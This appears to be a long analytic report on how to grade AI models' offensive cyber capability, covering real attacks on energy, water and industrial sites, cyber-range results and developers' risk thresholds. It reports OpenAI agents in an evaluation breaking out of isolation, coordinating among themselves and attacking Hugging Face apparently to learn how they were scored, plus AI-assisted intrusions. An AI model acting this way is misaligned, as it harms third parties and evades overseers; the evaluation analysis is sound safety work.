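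On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant in Poland. They were later found to have also hit a second, smaller plant, which they reached from a wind farm through a private mobile network used by the grid operator. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, said in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that it knew of no earlier attack by this route. The attackers studied the plant's network for about a week and then stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators recovered quickly. One step in the attack depended on a default password, so even an attack that deserves a high difficulty rating may succeed because of a simple security mistake.

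### Knowing how the machinery works

In Aliquippa and at the Polish plant, attackers reached industrial controllers but did little lasting harm. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a more damaging attack, in which an intruder wrecked part of the refrigeration system at an Israeli food plant. The intruder showed a considerable understanding of how industrial refrigeration works and where its safety weaknesses lie. Kaspersky's researchers found many of the other recent attempts on industrial equipment "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

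Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues more explicitly from the same incidents that understanding the machinery well enough to break it separates attackers who do physical damage from those who are only a nuisance. The food plant's compressors were beyond repair, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to cause harm.

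This explanation also fits Stuxnet. A score for hacking difficulty can leave out the industrial knowledge an attack requires. Sending a command to a controller may be easy, but knowing which command will ruin a compressor takes training in refrigeration. A model could be excellent at breaking in but lack this knowledge, or the reverse, so some evaluators have begun testing models on simulated industrial systems. Kaspersky's team expects AI to make up for attackers' lack of industrial knowledge soon.

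But the pattern rests on a handful of cases, and it applies to physical destruction more than to disruption. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. The student needed some skill with radios but no knowledge of how to damage a train. Attacks on ordinary office and data systems severely disrupted Colonial and Change Healthcare.

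### Damage that spreads beyond the target

In June 2017, hackers planted the NotPetya malware in a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments identified the hackers as Russian military. The malware spread through companies' Windows networks to organizations that had little to do with Ukraine's war with Russia, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the US drugmaker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

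A target-based grader would probably have given an accounting program a low grade. Adding Windows to the list of vital systems would fix this case, but Windows runs on so many computers that almost any attack would then count as an attack on a vital system. Asking how many other organizations run the same software would be more useful. Meta's zero-day threshold comes close to this by requiring the software to be popular.

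Capability-based grading does somewhat better than target-based grading, because it gives a high rating to a model that can attack widely used software, whoever the victim is. It still wouldn't have ranked NotPetya above Stuxnet, even though NotPetya did more damage. Stuxnet used several flaws that had no patch yet, and it damaged one plant. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and its makers did far less to contain it than Stuxnet's did.

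The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the same problem, though nothing is known to have spread from it. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the platform, where developers share AI models, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

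Capability-based graders would treat this as a serious warning because the agents coordinated a real attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital, so a strict target-based grader would rank the attack low. That grade would be too low if an attacker with similar access could tamper with models that other companies download. NotPetya similarly reached its victims through a trusted supplier.

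### Attacks carried out mostly by AI

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the mostly automated intrusion disclosed in November 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recounts that the AI found vulnerabilities, moved through networks and copied data from government agencies and technology companies. The harm is hard to measure because spies try to keep their victims' systems working. A skilled espionage campaign may cause almost no visible damage, even when the same access would have let the attackers shut those systems down.

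Earlier in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. The AI gave a novice uplift by doing much of the work that the criminal could not have done alone, but the operation fell well short of what GTG-1002 did.

An unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The stolen data included hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, though this is a trade site's summary and weaker evidence than an investigator's own count. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and reported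 the results in *AI in the Breach*.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While surveying the utility's office network, Claude identified a gateway between that network and the operational technology (OT), flagged it as a valuable target, and tried unsuccessfully to log in by guessing passwords. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

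This attempt ranks fairly low on difficulty. The tools relied on publicly known techniques, and Dragos concluded that current models don't give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems. But it also found that AI makes those systems easier for attackers already inside an office network to notice. The attacker needed someone to point out the gateway, and pointing it out took no exceptional hacking skill. If the gateway had still used a default password, as the controllers in Aliquippa did, the same attempt might have succeeded.

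A grade based only on difficulty would be low for a model that can only repeat the attacks on Colonial, Aliquippa and Change Healthcare. A capability-based grader could again argue that such a model adds little uplift, because people carried out those attacks without AI, but that argument is weak when one novice can attack 17 organizations in a month.

### A biased sample

Famous incidents are a poor sample of all attacks. People tend to remember an attack because it was ingenious or did a lot of damage, and they forget the thousands of easy attacks that did very little. Suppose harder attacks do tend to do more damage. The easy attacks in a sample of famous incidents would still be mostly damaging ones, because the harmless ones were forgotten, while ingenious attacks would be included whether or not they did damage. The link between difficulty and damage would then look weaker than it is,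 and might even appear reversed.

For this reason, the table can't show how strong the link is across all attacks. It does show large exceptions. These rule out using difficulty alone as a measure of damage, because a threshold that worked for the average attack but missed the one on Change Healthcare would not be much use.

Wider surveys have gaps too. Kaspersky ICS CERT lists 163 incidents at industrial organizations that the victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. It says the organizations that neglected the security of their automation systems suffered most, but this is the team's judgment rather than a statistical result. The list also leaves out victims who kept quiet or never noticed an attack. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's engineers. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about similar events, and its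 investigation took more than three months.

Skilled attackers are probably better at staying hidden, so hard attacks that did serious damage may be missing from the record. The malware fast16 was built in 2005 to corrupt simulations of nuclear explosions but became public only in 2026, and nobody knows how much damage it did. No cyberattack on record is known to have killed more than 50 people, the threshold in California's law, so the record can't show whether an attack that deadly would require rare skill or only a badly protected target.

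## How well can the difficulty of a hacking task be measured?

Testers can tell quite reliably whether a model completes a hacking task but are much worse at measuring how hard the task was. Capability-based grading needs both measurements. In December 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an OpenAI model had broken into its hardest practice network on all 12 tries. AISI considers that network significantly harder than the one it reported on in April but can't quantify the difference precisely, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

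### Four yardsticks

The simplest method is to sort tasks by expected difficulty and count how many a model solves at each level. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, did this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed in its Critical tier. The 226 challenges used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

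| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If the difficulty labels were right, each model's success rate should fall from one level to the next. But Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Some of this may be chance. Irregular's predictions may also have been off, or models may find different things hard than people do. In any of these cases, "solves Hard challenges" is a weaker basis for a tier than it sounds. The top level, Elite, also had only seven challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

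Measured success also depends on whether one success in several tries is enough. In another Irregular test, made up of ten long, multi-stage attacks, Astra completed nine at least once but succeeded only 59% of the time on average. Which figure matters more depends on how closely the target is monitored. A model that succeeds on one try in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. An attacker can probably make all ten against a server that nobody monitors, but a bank's security team might respond after the first.

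In a cyber range, testers can instead divide a planned attack into steps and count how many the model completes. The Last Ones, the range that AISI reported on in April, has 32 steps. Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, so testers can see models improving before any of them finishes. However, the steps are rarely equally hard. If the ninth step of a ten-step attack is the difficult one, models may complete only eight steps for a year, and then a modest improvement takes them to ten. Counting steps also requires a known route, which a range without a planted weakness doesn't have.

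The third measure is the time a human expert would need. Testers time experts on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate drops to, say, half. Hours are easier to compare across tests than labels such as "Hard". But timing people is expensive, since having ten experts attempt a week-long task takes ten weeks of skilled labor to produce one data point.

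Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Checking a thousand water pumps for a default password could take a person days, though it requires almost no skill. That may be a reason to measure time if the grader is worried about AI increasing the amount of work attackers can do.

The last measure is cost. The tester compares the cost of an attack with and without the model's help, counting wages, tools and computing. This measure is the closest to what an attacker cares about, but it requires an estimate of what criminals spend now, which they don't disclose.

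### The numbers in thresholds

Few developers have put numbers on these measures. METR, the evaluation organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gives an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers to adapt. There, a model reaches a dangerous tier if it can succeed half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR doesn't present this as its ideal threshold. The table compares it with figures that three developers have used.

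| Source | Threshold | What a tester has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's example | Success half the time on eight-hour expert tasks | How long experts take |
| Meta | A month of work by an expert team | How long whole teams take |
| Magic | A tenfold cut in cost | What the work costs with and without the model |
| OpenAI's 2023 draft, since dropped | A twofold saving in time | How fast people work with and without the model |

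Meta's figure is a hundred times METR's eight hours, since a team of five working eight hours a day for 20 days puts in 800 hours. Meta's figure would be much harder to check, because paying several expert teams to spend a month on each of dozens of tasks would be too expensive. A tester would have to time people on shorter tasks and extrapolate, or ask experts to guess.

Magic's and OpenAI's figures are ratios that measure how much the model improves on what people already do, regardless of how hard the task is. A model that halves the time it takes to deface a chess club's website has met a twofold threshold for that task. Like Amazon's threshold, the ratios also depend on what other tools people have.

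METR's example tier also includes a cost condition, covering models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR uses the eight-hour figure to make this testable. That is a reasonable choice, but it treats success on a set of challenges as evidence about damaging attacks, and that inference still depends on a judgment about targets.

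### Zero Energy

The most demanding recent test with public results is Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI reported on in December 2026. It simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows networks, one each for corporate staff, administration and research. Their protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically protects individual machines.

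Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately built in for models to find, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. This makes the test more realistic but failure harder to interpret, since a model might fail simply because there is no way in.

Each model started without login details, on an attacker's computer connected to the network. The goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research network. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond that goal, and no human helped them.

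| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Most of the headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

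AISI found that the models did more than apply known techniques to get in. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. A capability-based grader should give this behavior a lot of weight, since a model that can only repeat published attacks will fail once defenders have fixed the published flaws.

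Twelve successes in 12 tries is strong evidence of reliability, but a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test out of 20. The larger uncertainty is that all 12 runs used the same network, so they measure only how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy. Another company's network might have no flaw that the model can find.

### The caveats

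In the tests described in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI warns in the report that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Switching them off was the right choice for grading hazard, because safeguards can fail and a developer needs to know what would happen if they did.

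The lack of human defenders is a bigger problem. Software guarded the machines, but no security team or AI system watched for alarms or responded to them. The test therefore can't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access after someone noticed it, or do real damage on a working network. Irregular's results give some reason for doubt. Evasion, or avoiding detection, was the skill that improved least in its tests, and Zero Energy barely tested it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra did much better on most other tasks.

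A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a head start, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. They still had no login details, but AISI considers their position equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, it plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

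Several other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's might be. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The software had no patches from September 2026 or later. The goal was also only to take over an administrator account. That is a serious breach, but an attacker who wants to steal research or demand a ransom has more work to do afterward.

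Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services, no real employees and no forgotten old machines. This could have made the task easier or harder. A small network takes less time to explore, but it offers fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access and couldn't exploit employees who click on bad links or reuse passwords.

AISI treats the results as a minimum. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no direct evidence about uplift.

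### How many expert hours?

The published results for Zero Energy are in machine hours, which can't be converted directly into expert hours. Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time taken to build the test with the time taken to pass it.

This test therefore doesn't show how long a task, measured in expert time, the newest models can complete. Most experts would probably need more than one working day to find an unplanned route through a network like this one. If so, both Astra models succeeded on a task longer than the eight hours in METR's example, and far more often than the example requires. But the expert time here is an estimate for one task, and METR's threshold requires a set of challenges with measured human times.

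Cost is slightly easier to work with. If an expert charges $100 an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay for less than two hours of that person's time. For the model to be ten times cheaper, a human would have to charge at least $1,680 for the same job, or about 17 hours of work. This leaves out the cost of setting up the model and checking its results, but those costs would have to be large to change the answer.

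The cost also fell quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra and solved the range for 61% less. A cost threshold could separate the two models where a pass-or-fail grade would not, which is useful once several models can complete the hardest available task. However, a cost grade goes out of date every time computing gets cheaper, even if no model becomes more capable.

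### The same model with better tools

All of these measurements depend on the harness that connects a model to its tools. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, showed how much in September 2026, when it published an index of nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model got an attacker's computer and typed one command at a time, with no supporting software. The firm combined a score for finding flaws in compiled programs with a score for progress through a defended company network. It checked progress against network records so that models got no credit for false reports of success.

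Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first in Booz Allen's AI threat ranking with a score of 80. Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 49 and 46, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But when Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 a harness built for attacks, it rivaled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The harness helped the model stay on task, recover from failures and link single actions into a sustained operation.

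This compares Sonnet 5 with a harness to Mythos without one, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. But it does show that a score of 13 was a poor measure of what someone could do with Sonnet 5. Booz Allen concluded that graders should assess the whole system rather than the model alone.

That conclusion is awkward for developers, who must decide whether to release a model before they know what harnesses other people will build. If a model scores below a threshold in March and someone publishes a better harness in June, the same model may then cross the threshold. If the developer has made the model downloadable, nobody can recall it. A developer can reduce the problem by testing with the best harness it can build, leaving a margin, and testing again later. METR's example threshold applies to an "elicited" model, meaning one that testers have pushed to show its full ability.

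Refusals can distort scores too. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a closely related version tuned for security work carried it out. A low score may mean that a model was unable to do a task or that it refused, and a refusal offers little reassurance once someone finds a way around it.

Planted flaws can make models look better than they are. Nearly all models did well at finding a flaw that Booz Allen had planted, but all nine leading models tested on a real, unknown flaw in a large software library scored zero. The firm's report also credits Mythos with understanding that real flaw well enough to exploit it, and doesn't explain how this fits with the score of zero. Booz Allen's index didn't include Astra, which has discovered real zero-days in other tests. Those discoveries suggest that the gap in performance between planted and real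 flaws is closing.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. It published the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product it sells for disrupting attacks by autonomous AI, and a warning that cheap software can make a mediocre model dangerous helps sales. The size of the harness effect therefore deserves some caution. Its direction is unsurprising, since AISI, which has no product to sell, also expects better supporting software to improve results.

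### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Developers rarely describe how they turned test results into a decision, but OpenAI did so in some detail for Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, its top tier for hacking ability. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts.

A model can qualify as Critical either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or by carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In its August announcement, OpenAI quoted both conditions and mentioned significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, but gave no scores and didn't say which condition was in doubt.

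OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model. It began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

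By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its published evidence mostly concerned zero-days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which a model receives a known flaw and must build a working exploit. Since old flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently publicized flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

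This is good evidence that Astra can build zero-day exploits, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI described one browser and one operating system and has never said how many systems would be enough. Irregular adds a widely used database and a mobile phone. There was much less evidence about end-to-end attacks. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios are relevant to that condition, and Astra's rate of 59% was about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI didn't discuss them in its September 1 explanation.

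OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after first announcing it. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, though some of the training delays resulted from the Hugging Face break-in rather than the rating. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

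OpenAI had financial reasons both to avoid a Critical rating and to want one. The rating delays a product and restricts who can buy the full version. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards sales of AI for cyber defense as a crucial source of revenue, and those customers can see from the rating that the product is powerful. These motives don't show that the rating was wrong, but both are reasons to want outside tests.

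The system card OpenAI published with the release repeated the Critical finding. It also described three catastrophes that the safeguards should prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. OpenAI therefore based the tier on tasks and the safeguards partly on targets. In November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating, in a system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

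Zero Energy provided stronger evidence about end-to-end attacks on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's rating, specifically the condition about new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The unintended head start weakens this support slightly, because an end-to-end attack begins with first access and the models skipped part of that stage. Still, a model that invents its own route through the rest of a defended network has done most of what the condition describes.

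OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. A false alarm would have delayed it by a few weeks, while waiting for proof could have left a dangerous model under weaker security. But a rule like this works only if a test could show that a model is below the threshold, and a test can no longer show that once the model gets every question right.

### How quickly tests wear out

Capability-based tests have two large practical advantages. Testers can give several models the same task under the same conditions, and they can do this before the models are released. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before its release.

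But models outgrow tests quickly. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, and that a newer version soon solved both that range and an industrial one called Cooling Tower. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time they tried. The model that OpenAI released in July failed every run, and the one it released in September completed every run that wasn't interrupted. If models beat a range in less time than it takes to build, it can't support a scale with several tiers for long.

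Benchmarks made of many small problems become less useful in the same way. Once Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark could no longer show how much better the next model was. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra scored 39% on the version built from recent flaws. Astra may have seen the older flaws during training, and the newer ones may be harder, but the two scores can't show how much each contributed to the gap. Although the newer version will also need replacing, it is the better guide for a threshold, because an attacker looking for zero-days is also working on flaws that weren't in the training data.

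Regularly replacing a test keeps it useful but makes it harder to keep the meaning of a tier constant. Suppose a law required strict safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on the current version of a test. If the testers made each version harder, a model could score above 50% one year and below it the next with no change in ability. The testers would need to run a few old models on every new version to compare scores between versions, much as exam boards reuse some questions from year to year.

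### What counts as hardened

The term "hardened" poses a more basic problem. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model had built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The same card includes a finding from Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

Irregular's and OpenAI's conclusions don't contradict each other, since the two teams tested different things and much may depend on what "fully" means. In Irregular's browser challenge, the tester had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Astra broke into the browser's code, but against an ordinary browser it would have needed another flaw to get past that barrier. In OpenAI's test, it got past the sandbox. Someone who read only Irregular's conclusion might place Astra below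 Critical, while someone who read only OpenAI's would place it above.

Whether Zero Energy's network counts as hardened depends on whether the standard is a typical company or a well-run one. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and experts reviewed the result, so it is much better protected than a small water plant. But its patches were out of date by November, one important setting was off, and nobody was monitoring the network. Many real companies are defended as poorly or worse.

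A developer could avoid much of this argument by replacing the word with a list of conditions. The threshold would state how recent the patches must be, which protections must be on, whether a security team is responding, and where the attacker starts. Meta's example of a network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in partly does this. Two testers could still disagree about whether the list was strict enough, but they would know whether a given network met it. They could also tell a power company whether its control center was better or worse defended than the network the model had compromised.

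## Does general hacking skill carry over to power and water systems?

Skill at hacking ordinary networks seems to carry over to industrial ones, at least for reaching the equipment and making it move. It is much less clear whether it carries over to keeping a town without water for a week, because the main laboratory tests stop before that point.

If a model's score at hacking office networks predicts what it could do to a water plant, a developer gains little by building a separate test with pumps and valves. If it doesn't, a hazard tier based on that score could be too low for a model that is good with industrial controllers, or too high for one that handles them poorly.

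### Two hypotheses

One argument for carry-over is that intruders often have to cross a company's office network before they reach its operational technology (OT), and much of that work is the same at a power company as at a retailer. The OT devices themselves can also have ordinary weaknesses. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which an AI agent gained remote control of the heating settings on a manufacturer's heat pumps. The weaknesses the agent reported included exposed services and default passwords, which an attacker can exploit without understanding heating systems.

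The argument against carry-over is that plants differ from ordinary computer systems. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list specialized communication protocols, proprietary hardware and operating constraints that ordinary computers don't have. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the expertise this demands has often discouraged hackers, though the security experts quoted there think AI is lowering the barrier. An intruder who reaches a controller may also not know which command would ruin a compressor.

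If general hacking skill carries over to industrial systems, the models that do best on office networks should also do best on industrial ones, and improving general skill should raise both scores. If the skills are separate, strong models should get through the office network and then get stuck at the industrial control systems, and two models with equal scores on office networks could score very differently on industrial ones.

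### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use. A larger token budget lets a model work for longer.

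With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of the gains leveling off. A bigger budget costs money but takes no technical skill, so a novice can buy part of the improvement.

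The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack, so the model had covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work. (By April, AISI's estimate for the whole attack was 20 hours.)

Progress on Cooling Tower was much slower. The newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three. Even so, they were the first models to complete any of its steps reliably.

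The separate-skills hypothesis looked plausible at that point because Opus 4.6 had completed 31% of one range with the smaller budget, while the newest models had completed at most 20% of the other. But the percentages are not really comparable, because a step in one range may be far harder than a step in the other. Results from later in 2026 are more informative.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
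|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, with 100 million tokens | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

The two versions of Mythos Preview come from different points in the model's development. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the later one was much stronger. This is why reports from the same spring differ on whether Mythos could complete the industrial range.

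AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, which are made up of ordinary computers and networks. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking OT, because it never got far enough to show what it could do with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps rather than at the control system, so Cooling Tower was in effect a second test of ordinary hacking for both models.

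AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos then did better on both ranges. The carry-over hypothesis predicts this result. A general-purpose model became better at crossing office networks, and in three attempts it also got through the industrial part.

Still, with only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. The score also combines the chance of getting through the ordinary network with the chance of then completing the industrial part. A model that gets through the ordinary network only 30% of the time but never fails after that would average three successes in ten. So would a model that always gets through the ordinary network but fails at the controls 70% of the time, even though its industrial skills would be much worse. AISI didn't say where the seven failed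 attempts stopped.

AISI could separate general hacking skill from skill at attacking industrial systems by starting some attempts inside the industrial network. Comparing many models of about the same age would also help. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When models improve this quickly, almost any two skills will rise together over time, whether or not one depends on the other.

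Later models haven't settled the question. Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved, has no industrial section.

### Planning an attack and carrying one out

Other tests have focused on industrial systems, but they measure different parts of an attack. In some, the model produces a plan or an analysis, while in others it can act on real equipment.

| Test | Who ran it | What the AI worked on | Result |
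|---|---|---|---|
| Attack plans, 2026 | Frenos | Information about potential targets | Success rates from 5.2% to about 90% |
| OT contest, 2025 | Dragos | Industrial files, logs and recorded network traffic | 32 of 34 challenges, sixth place |
| Controller test, 2026 | Forescout | A real controller, with a researcher's help | Success after about 8 hours and $536 |
| OT laboratory, 2026 | Booz Allen | Physical equipment in an isolated laboratory | Every objective met in eight scenarios |

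*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study in which Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach specific objectives. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) did better than those three, at 36.2%, while the best American one reached 5.2%.

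If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250 full-plan attempts, too many for chance to explain gaps this large. The gaps are the best evidence here for the separate-skills hypothesis, because knowing that a model was at the frontier wouldn't have helped anyone predict whether it would succeed 18% or 90% of the time. But some models may have scored lower because they refused part of the work. Frenos also didn't name the models, so nobody can compare their plans with their scores on office networks. If the three successful models were also the three best general hackers, the same figures would support carry-over.

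Frenos's test didn't require any model to carry out its plan, and a sound plan can fail at the first step if, for example, a password has recently changed. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a more capable one could have given the models an advantage.

The Dragos contest tested analysis. Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated the Monterrey intrusion, ran it for 48 hours in October 2025, and more than 1,000 teams entered. An AI agent made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth, solving 32 of the 34 challenges. The top three human teams each solved 33.

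The agent's makers stopped it after 24 hours, but they gave it every available hint and accepted the loss of points. People also fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and provided some guidance. Many of the challenges required the kind of work an investigator does after an attack, such as examining recorded traffic or a suspicious file. The result shows that the agent could make sense of industrial data, but not that it could disrupt a running plant.

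The same agent solved 19 of 20 challenges (95%) in a general hacking contest and 94% in the industrial contest, so the change of subject made almost no difference. The two contests may not have been equally hard, though, and the account comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work for the agent's maker.

Researchers at Forescout, a security company, had built an attack on one industrial controller and tested whether Anthropic's Claude could adapt it to a different one. A researcher and Claude worked together in interactive sessions, and Claude could try its code on the actual device, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. They succeeded, but Claude needed a great deal of help (Paganini, 2026, *$536 and 8 Hours*). Controllers of this general type run equipment at water utilities (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit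 flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

This is evidence of what an expert can do with a model, but it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. It doesn't quite measure uplift either, because that would require knowing how long the researchers would have needed without Claude.

Later in the work, the AI wrote code that permanently destroyed the controller by accident. An attacker who wanted to control a process quietly would have failed, but one who only wanted to stop the plant might have been satisfied, and would have needed no knowledge of the machinery. Knowing how to break a compressor may matter less if an intruder can wreck the controller that runs it, though a broken controller is usually easier to replace than a broken compressor.

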